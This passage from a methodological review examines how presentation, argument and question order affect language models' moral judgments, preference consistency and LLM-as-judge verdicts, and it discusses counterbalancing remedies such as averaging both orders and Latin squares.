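The researchers didn't collect written answers. They recorded the probability that the model's first word, or token, would be "1" or "2", so each choice is a number such as 70% rather than a simple verdict. They then applied three tests to each set:

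- The weak test asks whether a single ranking exists such that the model favors the higher-ranked violation in every pair with a probability of at least 50%.
- The decisive test is the same but requires at least 90%.
- The mixture test allows the model to have several rankings and draw one at random for each choice.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example that shows why the mixture test is needed. A student's adviser always picks the closest meeting place, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over time, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. These majorities form a cycle, so she fails the weak test, but she passes the mixture test because she has a clear ranking every day.

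Another adviser chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. He passes the weak test but fails the mixture test. Each of the first two preferences is absent 10% of the time, so both hold at least 80% of the time. Whenever both hold, he should choose the alumni center over the coffee shop, so he should make that choice at least 80% of the time.

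The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed.

| Model | Weak test | Decisive test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models (out of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The choices were far from random. Only 5,040 of the about 2.1 million ways to choose a winner in each of 21 pairs (0.24%) form a ranking, so a model that picked each winner at random would almost never pass the weak test. But that test treats a probability of 51% the same as one of 99%, and most of the rankings included at least one pair where the model was fairly unsure.

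The mixture test is strict in a different way, because it allows almost no error. A model that chooses A over B and B over C with 99% probability must choose A over C with at least 98% probability. At 95%, it would fail despite being very consistent by ordinary standards. One of Llama 4's sets passed the decisive test but failed the mixture test. The low total of 13 therefore shows that random draws from several rankings rarely explain the choices exactly, but some sets may have failed by only a small margin.

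### Reversing the order

Wasson and colleagues compared the results from the two presentation orders for each model and severity level. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of the 30 comparisons. The breakdown below comes from their published rankings.

| Result in the two orders | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same ranking | 2 |
| Different rankings | 12 |
| A ranking in one order only | 8 |
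| No ranking in either order, with different cycles | 6 |
| No ranking in either order, with the same cycle | 2 |

The 12 pairs of different rankings include both very small and very large changes. Seven came from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and in these the two rankings differed on only one to three of the 21 pairs of principles. At the highest severity level, for example, reversing the presentation order made GPT-5.2 swap sanctity and authority, which were fifth and sixth in its ranking. A shift from 51% to 49% on one pair would be enough to cause this swap. Wasson and colleagues did not test how many of the altered rankings resulted from such small shifts, so the figure of 26 out of 30 doesn't show how strongly order affected the choices.

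The other five came from Llama 4, Gemini and Grok, and in these the two rankings disagreed on 17 to 20 of the 21 pairs. In one order, Grok's choices ranked a man blocking his wife from leaving home as the worst violation at the highest severity level, and a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans as the least bad. In the other order, these two swapped places.

A strong bias toward one position could reverse nearly every pair, but it doesn't easily explain why some of these rankings look sensible when read backward. With the order reversed, Grok's ranking at the lowest severity level, read from last to first, is physical care, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, sanctity, loyalty. GPT-5.2's ranking of the same violations in the original order is physical care, fairness, liberty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, loyalty. If someone scored the reversed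 prompts without switching the labels "1" and "2" back, even a model that ignored order would produce a mirror image like this. No direct evidence shows that this happened, but the near-total reversals are surprising enough to warrant checking them against the published probabilities.

The results also may not apply to models in ordinary use, because the researchers turned reasoning off and the probability of the first token may not match the verdict a model would reach after writing an explanation. Huang found that reasoning reduced the largest position effects, so it might also make rankings more stable, but this experiment didn't test that. The researchers left out Anthropic's Claude models because they don't provide the necessary probabilities.

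### Rankings that appear in averages

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all six severity levels and both orders, four of the five models passed the weak and mixture tests. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. None passed the decisive test. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averaged choices, although it had failed that test on all 12 of its separate sets.

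A simple example shows how averaging can do this. Each number is the probability that a model judges the first violation worse than the second.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | None |
| Reversed order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | None |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A, B, C |

In one order, the model favors A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other, it reverses all three preferences. Both sets of preferences are cycles, but the averages across the two orders rank A above B and B above C. These averages also pass the mixture test, which neither order passes by itself. They correctly predict how often the model would choose each violation if the order were random, but the model doesn't follow the resulting ranking in either order.

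Averaging can also uncover a real preference. Suppose a model rates C worse than B by 0.6 and B worse than A by 0.6, on the logistic scale from earlier sections, and favors whichever violation comes first by 1. In the original prompts, A comes before B and C, and B comes before C.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | None |
| Reversed order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 | C, B, A |
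| Average | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 | C, B, A |

In the original order, the position effect is strong enough to reverse the two close choices but not the choice between A and C, so it creates a cycle. The average recovers the model's true ranking. An evaluator who saw only the averages couldn't tell whether the model had a ranking in both orders, one or neither. (When to average is a question for the section on counterbalancing.)

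GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth severity level in both orders, although Wasson and colleagues report that the averages matched none of the individual rankings. They call the orderly averages an "aggregation artifact", a term that fits Gemini better than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, so its average summarizes a fairly consistent pattern. Gemini had a ranking in only half of its sets, and some of those rankings were nearly opposite.

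Averaging doesn't always make choices look more orderly. If every set passes the mixture test, their average must pass too, but this isn't true of the weak test. Llama 4's averaged choices contained cycles in 11 of the 35 groups of three principles (31%). That is more than in any of its individual sets and slightly more than the 25% expected from coin tosses.

Averaging over severity is a separate problem because each level uses different violations. A model could reasonably judge one act of disloyalty worse than one act of cheating and reverse that judgment for another pair. People also rated the physical care violation as more serious than the loyalty violation at every level. The models' agreement in ranking physical care first and loyalty last may therefore partly reflect how bad these particular acts were, not how much weight the models give the principles.

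### Indifference and multiple rankings

Averaging over presentation order also affects one of the best-known claims that models have coherent values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They averaged each model's choices across the two orders and found cycles in less than 1% of groups of three outcomes for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. This is strong evidence that the averaged choices form a consistent ranking, but it doesn't show how often cycles would occur if each pair were presented in only one order.

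Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models express indifference through order effects. A language model that has no preference but must answer "A" or "B" may always answer "A", and averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split. As evidence, they show that a statistical model of each system's preferences predicts its choices better when fitted to the averages. Indifference probably explains some order effects, since position matters most when options are close. But averaging would also improve the fit if position were hiding a real preference, as in the second example above, so the better fit doesn't show that the systems were indifferent.

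Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to rule out presentation order as the cause of cycles in models' choices. They asked seven open-weight models which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, using 50 characters from the Moral Machine, and also tested the models on jokes, city populations and isotope half-lives. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Cycles like this remained significant in every model and task when the researchers analyzed each prompt wording and presentation order separately.

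So the inconsistencies don't come only from mixing different orders. But fixing the order doesn't remove the effect of position, which can create a cycle within a single order, as the second example also shows.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices combine several rankings, each consistent by itself. On the Moral Machine task, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human data. Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings predict choices better than one, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture of rankings could reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. A mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without matching the probabilities exactly, so the low pass rate on Wasson and colleagues' test is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' results.

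### Comparison with people

People seem to do better on the same kinds of test. Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, tested 28 people and found everyone's choices consistent with both the weak test and the mixture test. Like most of the models' sets, these choices did not fit a version that allowed few departures from a single ranking. The earlier paper by Regenwetter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about choices outside ethics. It reanalyzed more than 20 studies of people and animals, many designed to produce cycles, and found no more violations than chance would explain.

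However, comparing 28 out of 28 people with 36 out of 60 sets exaggerates the difference between people and models. Researchers estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated trials, so a person fails the tests only if the violation is too large to be explained by sampling error. A language model's probabilities are known exactly, so even a tiny violation counts. Wasson and colleagues also cite the study of 28 people as an example of research that combines responses across items or conditions. The models' averaged choices may therefore be the fairer comparison, and with those, four of the five models passed the same two tests.

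A person's ranking can pass these tests and still depend on how the question is asked. In *Moral preference reversals* (2024), Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants and found that changing the judgment task or how the actions were presented could reverse which of two actions people judged more moral.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) compared people and models more directly, but on gambles. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, they gave 20 models sets of gambles from classic experiments on people, and report that the models violated transitivity far more often than the people had.

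They also showed 12 of the models a record of their 10 most recent choices before each new one. On average, the models passed the weak test in 22.7 of 30 conditions without the record and 11.1 with it. The sequence of earlier choices also made a large difference. Across 10 random sequences, the number of conditions in which Llama 2 13B passed the mixture test ranged from 0 to 30.

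## Order of arguments and questions in conversations with language models

Most of the tests in the last two sections put everything into one prompt. In a conversation, a model also reads the user's earlier messages and its own replies. The user might mention a reason for acting before or after a reason against it, ask one question before another, or describe a second dilemma after getting a verdict on the first. A large experiment has tested the order of arguments, but there is much less evidence on the order of questions and almost none on the order of moral cases.

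### Arguments for and against acting

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of two arguments changes the advice a model gives. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about risky situations an AI agent might face. Each came with one reason for an action and one reason against it. In one, someone on a small budget needs supplies for a charity event. A dollar store sells enough of them cheaply, but the goods come from sweatshops.

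In half of the conversations, the user gave both reasons in the opening message. In the other half, the user gave one reason, read the model's reply, and then gave the other. Both formats ended with the question "So what do I do?" The researchers ran each format with the reason for acting either first or second.

They also varied whether the user stated a view (for, against or none) and what else came up before the final question: nothing, a relevant new fact, small talk, the same fact in capital letters, or the same small talk in capital letters. This made 60 versions of each dilemma, and 48,000 conversations in total across GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

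The models answered in free text, so Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each reply on a nine-point scale from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to +1 ("definitely do it"). Two people checked a sample of 50 replies per model. Their ratings exactly matched Gemini's 86% of the time and each other's 94% of the time.

Reversing the order of the two reasons changed the direction of the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. On average, the models gave more weight to the reason that came last, which is a recency effect. This average effect was significant when the reasons came in separate messages, but not for any model when both were in the opening message.

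The table shows the difference between the formats at an earlier point in the conversation, when the model had heard both reasons and nothing new had come up. The differences are calculated from estimates in the paper's appendix. Positive numbers mean the advice leaned toward the reason that came last.

| Model | Everyday, one message | Everyday, separate messages | AI agent, one message | AI agent, separate messages |
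|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.01 | 0.67 | −0.03 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | −0.14 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The numbers are on a logarithmic scale. An effect of 1.34 means that putting the reason against acting after the reason for it cuts the odds of a more favorable rating to about a quarter, and an effect of 0.41 means that it cuts them to about two thirds. All eight effects for separate messages are in the direction of recency, though neither of Claude's is significant at this stage. The effects for a single message are small and go in both directions.

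The flip rate is harder to interpret than the average effect because some of the flips are probably noise. Tennant and colleagues set the models to answer as predictably as possible but ran each conversation only once, so they couldn't measure how often the advice would change if the order stayed the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that other models' verdicts on personal conflicts sometimes changed between identical requests. The rating step could also add noise, since a small error near the middle of the scale can turn weak advice to act into weak advice not to act. But random errors wouldn't consistently favor the last reason, so they can't explain the average effect.

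The dilemmas also came from a collection designed so that reasonable people could disagree about them, and order matters most in close cases.

When the reasons are split between two messages, the model replies after reading only one side, and this reply stays in the conversation. Any tendency to stay consistent with that reply should have given the first reason more influence. The last reason had more influence anyway, so the effect of order was apparently strong enough to outweigh any such tendency. Replacing the model's first reply with the same neutral one, such as "Go on", in both orders would show how much the model's own reply matters.

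### Giving more weight to the latest message

Tennant and colleagues argue that a model whose verdict depends on such details has reasoned badly, just as a model that answers 4 to "3 + 1" and 5 to "1 + 3" has failed at arithmetic. The comparison works only if the order of the reasons contains no relevant information.

A model should change its advice during a conversation if it receives important new information. If the reason for acting is worth +0.6 on the rating scale and the reason against is worth −0.6, the model's rating should end at 0 in either order. It should go from 0 to +0.6 and back to 0 when the reason for acting comes first, and from 0 to −0.6 and back to 0 when the reason against comes first. With a recency effect, the rating might end at −0.2 when the reason against comes last and +0.2 when the reason for acting comes last.

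A model may have reason to give the latest message some extra weight. If a user mentions the sweatshops after being told to buy the supplies, the model could reasonably infer that the user doubts the advice, since people often bring up what they think the other person has overlooked. The researchers chose the order in the experiment, but the model had no way of knowing that. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a user might raise considerations later to persuade the model.

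This could also explain why the average effect disappeared when both reasons came in one message, since the user was not responding to any advice. But the result would be the same if models gave more weight to what they had read most recently, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Even if the model is right about the user's doubts, those doubts don't always bear on what the user should do. One dilemma is whether a couple should use a surrogate mother. If they keep returning to their worry about exploiting her, that may be a sign that they would regret going ahead. But in the dilemma involving sweatshop workers, mentioning the workers last doesn't make them any worse off.

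Claude's results also make it unlikely that the whole effect comes from deference to the user. When users said what they thought they should do, GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models shifted toward that view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, on a scale with a range of 2 points. Claude did not shift significantly. Yet Claude's final advice did show a significant recency effect over all the conversations with separate messages. It would be odd for Claude to defer to a view it had to infer from the order of two messages but not to one the user stated outright.

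In a direct test, the user would explain that the reasons come from a list in random order. If the recency effect remained, it could not be because the model treated the user's choice of what to mention last as meaningful. Giving people the same conversations would also help, because this experiment had no human comparison group.

### Clinton, Gore and the QQ equality

Researchers have studied question order in people for much longer, mostly with opinion polls. One of the best-known examples is a Gallup poll from September 1997 on whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives these figures:

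| | Clinton is honest | Gore is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton question first | 50% | 60% |
| Gore question first | 57% | 68% |

Gore led by 18 points among people asked about either man first, but by only 3 points among those asked about either man second. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (2017) calls this an assimilation effect, because the answer about the second man moves toward the answer about the first.

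Order changed both ratings, but the share of people who called one man honest and the other not was almost the same, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. The QQ equality ("QQ" stands for "quantum question") is the claim that this share doesn't depend on the order. To test it, researchers add the share who said yes about Clinton and no about Gore to the share who said no about Clinton and yes about Gore, then subtract the total for one order from the total for the other. The equality holds if the difference is zero.

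This is compatible with a large order effect. The share of people who called each man honest was 7 or 8 points higher when the Gore question came first. That would happen if 7 or 8 people in every 100 called both men honest in this order and neither man honest in the other order. These people would give matching answers either way, so the share of differing answers would stay the same.

The equality comes from a model of judgment that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which asking a question changes the state that the next question measures. The model doesn't require quantum physics in the brain. Kang reports that Zheng Wang and colleagues found that the equality held closely in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys. This result is impressive because the model predicts a difference of exactly zero and has no parameters that can be adjusted to fit the data.

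Kang proves that a simple non-quantum process also satisfies the equality, so a good fit doesn't show that the quantum model is correct. In this process, people repeat their first answer with probability *r*, and otherwise answer the second question as they would have if it had come first. With *r* = 0.4, the Clinton-first group should rate Gore at 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 68% = 61%, and the Gore-first group should rate Clinton at 57%. Both figures are very close to the real results.

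But this process predicts that 30% of people would give different answers about the two men, when only about 22% did. It also predicts larger order effects when the answers to two questions differ more, and Kang notes that the two are almost unrelated in the human data (a correlation of 0.04). So repetition isn't a good general explanation of human order effects, though it shows that the equality can hold for more than one reason.

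*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) derives other equalities that the quantum model requires and finds that the Clinton–Gore poll data clearly violate them. It concludes that the data nearly satisfy the QQ equality almost by luck.

### Putting a model in place of survey respondents

Kang wanted to know whether language models satisfy the equality as human populations do. The pilot study asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, pairs of yes-or-no questions in one conversation. Kang measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" or "no" rather than collecting many separate answers, then put each answer into the conversation in turn and measured the probabilities for the second question. In effect, this treated a 60% probability of "yes" as if 60% of a population had said yes.

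That failed because the model's answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of 18 question pairs when it answered as itself, and for 7 of 8 pairs when Kang told it to answer as a survey respondent.

The equality is of little use with answers like these. A model that always answers "yes" to both questions satisfies it, because the share of differing answers is 0% in both orders. If one answer instead flips to "no" when the order changes, that share jumps to 100%, the largest possible violation. If both answers flip to "no", the share stays at 0%, so the model satisfies the equality even though changing the order reversed both answers.

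Swapping the labels that stood for "yes" and "no" also changed some of the results, much as printed answer labels affected moral verdicts in the studies described earlier. Kang concludes that researchers should check whether a model's probabilities are spread out enough before comparing them with survey data. Even if they are, they would describe one model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among people.

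The pilot covers only one small model, which may be unusual. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested how a model's own answer to one question affects its answer to the next, using 22 open models and 3,600 question pairs on topics including foods, animals, hobbies and social groups. For example, a model might answer whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong fixed the first answer as "yes" in one conversation and "no" in the other and kept everything else the same, so any difference in the second answer had to come from that word.

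The first answer did influence the second. Armstrong traced most of this influence to a pattern in the model's internal activity that records which answer it gave. Removing the pattern left at most 17% of the influence in any model. But the pattern's effect on later answers varied. Strengthening the "yes" pattern made a later "yes" less likely for 0% to 21% of questions in three models before instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), for 14% to 49% in the tuned versions of those models, and for 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that Kang used. In that last model, changing only the system prompt could also reverse the pattern's effect.

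So a model's second answer doesn't always move toward its first. Armstrong also measured the influence on a logarithmic scale, where a fall in the probability of "yes" from 99.9% to 99% counts as a large change. The model would still almost always answer "yes", so a large measured influence doesn't necessarily change the model's answers. The questions stayed in the same order within each comparison, so the experiment isolates one way in which question order could matter and doesn't measure the full effect of reversing two questions.

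### Models and people on the same questions

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) compared models with people more directly by testing GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks that Cao and colleagues had given to human participants in 2019. In one task, a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Participants estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, learned that one of the two had recently talked to air traffic control, and estimated the chance again. They also estimated how many pilots and flight attendants talk to air traffic control, either before or after the other questions.

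Asking about air traffic control first changed the probabilities that both models gave. It had no detectable effect on the 348 people.

The contrast looks less sharp in an earlier experiment in the same paper, which used the same procedure with a doctor, a nurse and the news that one of them had performed surgery. Order affected people too, but less strongly than it affected the models. The effect was 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude, on a scale from 0 (no difference between the orders) to 1 (every answer in one order was higher than every answer in the other).

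This scale measures how consistently the answers differ, not the size of the difference. All 210 of Claude's final estimates were 100% when the questions about how many doctors and nurses perform surgery came first, and the median was 95% when those questions came last. The effect looks very large because Claude's answers hardly varied, but the typical difference was about five percentage points.

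The shift may not be an error. The models nearly always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, and the right answer is 100%. Claude always answered 100% when it had already stated the 0% figure. Order may have mattered because the earlier question led Claude to take a relevant fact into account, much as someone who considers Push first might notice a neglected consideration before judging Switch.

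These tasks involve estimating probabilities, but a pilot study in the same paper is closer to a moral judgment. The models read about someone who said that a man who had, for example, put out a fire was more likely to be a firefighter than a woman who had done the same. They then rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent that person was to say so. The models' ratings depended on whether the man or the woman came first in the prompt, but people's ratings did not. This may not be purely an order effect, because the two versions of a similar task in Vitali and Banaji's main experiment also differed in wording. In one, the person said that the man was more likely to have the job, and in the other, that the woman was less likely to.

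Sometimes people show an order effect and models mostly don't. For example, people tend to rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 21 pairs of countries and found this pattern in only 9 of 96 combinations of model, prompt wording and randomness setting. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five. The models were older and the question wasn't a moral one, but the result is a reason not to assume that models are always more sensitive to order than people. According to Wasson and colleagues, it is unsettled whether order and wording affect models' moral judgments more than people's.

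### Switch and Push in one conversation

None of these experiments shows whether models have the case order effect found in people. People approve less of diverting the trolley in Switch after judging Push, but they judge Push about the same after judging Switch. Testing this in a model would require presenting both cases in one conversation, in each order, and comparing its verdicts with those it gives when the cases are in separate conversations. No published experiment seems to have done this.

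Several studies come close to testing this. Himmelreich used both cases but put them in separate prompts, so neither could affect the other. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) had models judge dilemmas about honesty one at a time, and note that they didn't investigate whether a sequence of dilemmas would change the answers.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* comes closest to testing order effects in conversations. It compared models' answers when all the scenarios appeared in one running conversation with their answers when the questions were asked separately. The comparison included judgments about patients whose drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have contributed to their illness. The models held patients somewhat more responsible for their behavior in the running conversation (about 4.4 on a 5-point scale, compared with 4.0). On four other questions,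 which used a 7-point scale, ratings differed between the formats by 0.56 points on average, but the differences went in both directions, so the average change was only 0.04 when direction is counted.

But the researchers never reversed the order of the scenarios, so these differences don't establish that case order had an effect. They could have come from earlier questions about the same patient.

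In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) used a design that researchers could adapt for moral cases. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, whether an online comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. They judged each item on its own and after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, which were 90% "yes" in some conversations and 90% "no" in others. The earlier judgments changed the probability of a verdict by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as strong for items on which the model had been unsure, and 5 earlier judgments had as much effect as 50.

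Temkit reports that verdicts moved toward the earlier ones, and that a history of "no" had about 1.5 times the effect of a history of "yes", which would resemble the asymmetry in people's trolley verdicts. However, the paper defines its score so that movement toward the earlier verdicts is positive, and its average score is negative (−0.054). The direction of the shift is therefore less clear than its size.

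For Switch and Push, the experiment would need the two cases judged alone, each case judged after the other, and each judged after an unrelated case. These invented figures show what a human-like result might look like:

| | Approves of acting in Switch | Approves of acting in Push |
|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 80% | 20% |
| After an unrelated case | 80% | 20% |
| After the other trolley case | 60% | 20% |

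Here, approval in Switch falls by 20 points after Push, while approval in Push doesn't change after Switch. If approval in Switch also fell to 60% after the unrelated case, the drop would not be specific to Push. Fixing the model's first verdict, as Armstrong did, would separate the effect of reading Push from the effect of having condemned it.

The standard trolley cases may be a poor choice for testing order effects in language models. Himmelreich's models nearly always approved of pulling the lever when the prompt described Switch in full. Push could move a model this certain toward disapproval, and the model could still answer "yes" almost every time. The training data also probably contains a great deal about trolley problems, perhaps including the experiments on order. Troop and Lagnado's hospital cases would be less familiar, and human results already exist for them in both orders.

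About 70 conversations per condition would usually be enough to detect a drop from 94% to 78%, like the one Lanteri and colleagues found for Switch. Detecting a five-point change, about the size of Temkit's average effect, would take roughly 1,600 per condition if verdicts were close to evenly split. Running that many conversations with a model is easy, but the results would cover only that model and one wording of the cases, so researchers would also need to repeat the test with other models and wordings.

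## Randomization, counterbalancing and their limits

Balancing the order removes an order effect from an average only if the two orders shift the result by equal amounts in opposite directions. This is roughly true when a rater compares two responses, because a response gains about as much from coming first as it loses from coming second. It isn't true of Switch and Push. People judge Switch more harshly after Push, but people who see Switch first have no earlier case to shift their judgment the other way, so an average over both orders keeps half of the effect.

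The best precaution depends on the kind of order effect, and each one leaves something behind.

| Order effect | Main precautions | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Response position | Random position, or both orders for every pair | Individual labels may still depend on position |
| Case order | One case per person or conversation, or balanced sequences | Balanced averages still include carry-over |
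| Question order | Separate conversations, or a random order of questions | Separate answers may differ from answers in a running conversation |
| Argument order | Both orders, with separate results for each | The verdict may differ between orders |
| Answer order | Both print orders, combined with different wordings and labels | The prompt still describes the options in some order |

### Comparing two responses

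The easiest precaution is to choose at random which response comes first. Neither response then has an advantage on average, but position can still determine individual labels. If a rater with a flip rate of 20% sees each of 100 pairs only once, position determines about 20 of the labels, and nobody can tell which ones.

Presenting every pair in both orders identifies those 20 pairs but doubles the number of judgments. The developer can then count each reversal as a tie, worth half a win to each response, or average the two results. These rules are equivalent if the rater only names a winner, but they can differ if the rater is a model that gives probabilities.

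For example, a model might give response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The winner changes with the order, so the first rule records a tie, whereas the average of 65% still favors A. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 71%. If the model follows the logistic formula with a position term, this cancels the position effect exactly, because the term adds the same amount to A's log-odds in one order as it subtracts in the other. Averaging the probabilities also removes the advantage of coming first, but it understates the difference between the responses, as explained in the section on reward models.

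*OSCAR* measured this shrinkage in real model judges after averaging both orders. Llama 4 Scout's estimated sensitivity to quality was 54% of the estimate that accounted for position, and a small Gemma model's was 71%. The median across 15 judges was 93%, so averaging works fairly well for most of them. For the others, researchers can record which response came first and estimate the position effect together with quality. *DIAL* (2026) uses this approach and notes that the choice of comparisons determines whether the position effect can be estimated. For example, if response A always came first, its quality could not be separated from the effect of its position.

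A third rule discards every pair whose verdict reverses when the order is swapped, which can waste a lot of data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. *Writing-Zero* used a stricter filter, keeping only pairs for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the known preference in both orders. This left half of its 1,000 pairs.

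Discarding reversals also distorts the remaining data when verdicts are partly random. Suppose a judge sees each pair in both orders, ignores position, and picks the better response 70% of the time. It picks that response twice in 49% of pairs and the other one twice in 9%, so the better response wins 84% of the remaining pairs. This doubles its log-odds of winning. The same doubling occurs with a position effect if the two verdicts are independent and follow the logistic formula. A developer could correct for this, but the filter also removes close pairs more often than easy ones, so a reward model would have fewer examples from which to learn fine distinctions.

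*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* uses two of these rules. When its judge, Rubric-ARM, labels pairs for training a language model directly on preferences, the researchers keep only pairs with the same winner in both orders. When the judge supplies rewards during reinforcement learning, they average its two verdicts, so a response that wins in only one order gets half the reward. *Writing-Zero* uses a stricter rule, giving a response +1 if it wins every vote and −1 otherwise. Its researchers leave open whether mixed votes should earn 0 instead.

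Whatever the rule for scoring reversals, their direction is worth recording. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined order-dependent verdicts on a set of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 such verdicts, choosing the second position both times in 87% of them and the first position both times in only one case. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 142, with 48% favoring the second position and 27% the first. Recording them all as ties would hide a strong bias in one model and a weaker one in the other.

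No rule for combining verdicts can recover a preference that the verdicts don't reflect. In one dataset that *OSCAR* analyzed, a version of DeepSeek R1 judged the same pairs in both orders and chose the first response more than 99% of the time. Averaging its verdicts across the two orders would produce a tie for almost every pair.

### When both orders are worth the cost

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested position effects in 15 judges. Eight were typed decision models like JEV, which return probabilities instead of text. The other seven were ordinary language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026. The researchers swapped the order of the responses and counted how many verdicts changed, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent an identical prompt twice.

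The two older language models changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 beyond those chance changes, but none of the five newer ones changed more than 6. All eight decision models had a clear position effect, up to 24 per 100. Every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order of the responses, but that instruction alone did not reliably prevent position effects.

Running the decision models in both orders and averaging the probabilities changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. This doubles the cost, so whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on the judge's price. A typical language model from 2026 cost 37 times as much per judgment as a typical decision model, so a developer could run a decision model in both orders and still pay far less than for one judgment from the language model.

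To save money, a developer could repeat only the uncertain comparisons. Across most of the irrelevant changes that Lukassen and colleagues tested, including swapped positions, decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. This shortcut would be risky if position strongly affected the verdicts, since the judge might be confident only because of the position.

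Different human annotators should usually see the two orders of a pair, because a person who sees the same pair twice may remember their first answer. If four annotators label each pair, two can see each order without collecting extra labels. If a coin toss decided the order for each annotator, all four would see the same order for one pair in eight on average.

Over a large dataset, random order is nearly as good as exact balance. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared the two on a related problem, in which models scored responses and researchers varied the order of the score options. Averages over ten random orders matched human scores about as well as averages over ten balanced ones, and three random orders provided most of the benefit. One fixed order was clearly worse only for strongly biased models.

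### Sequences of cases

When people judge several cases in a row, a balanced Latin square can spread carry-over effects evenly across the cases. Four cases require only four of the 24 possible orders, with a quarter of the participants assigned to each.

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

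Each case appears once in every position and directly follows every other case exactly once. B, for instance, follows A in group 1, D in group 3 and C in group 4. Each row after the first replaces every letter in the row above with the next letter of the alphabet, and D with A. With a suitable first row, this method works for any even number of cases. An odd number generally requires a second square with every row reversed, so three cases need all six possible orders.

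The square balances only the effect of the immediately preceding case. For example, A comes exactly two places before B and D, but never before C. This could matter, because in the Göttingen experiment disapproval of Push carried over to Switch even with three other cases in between.

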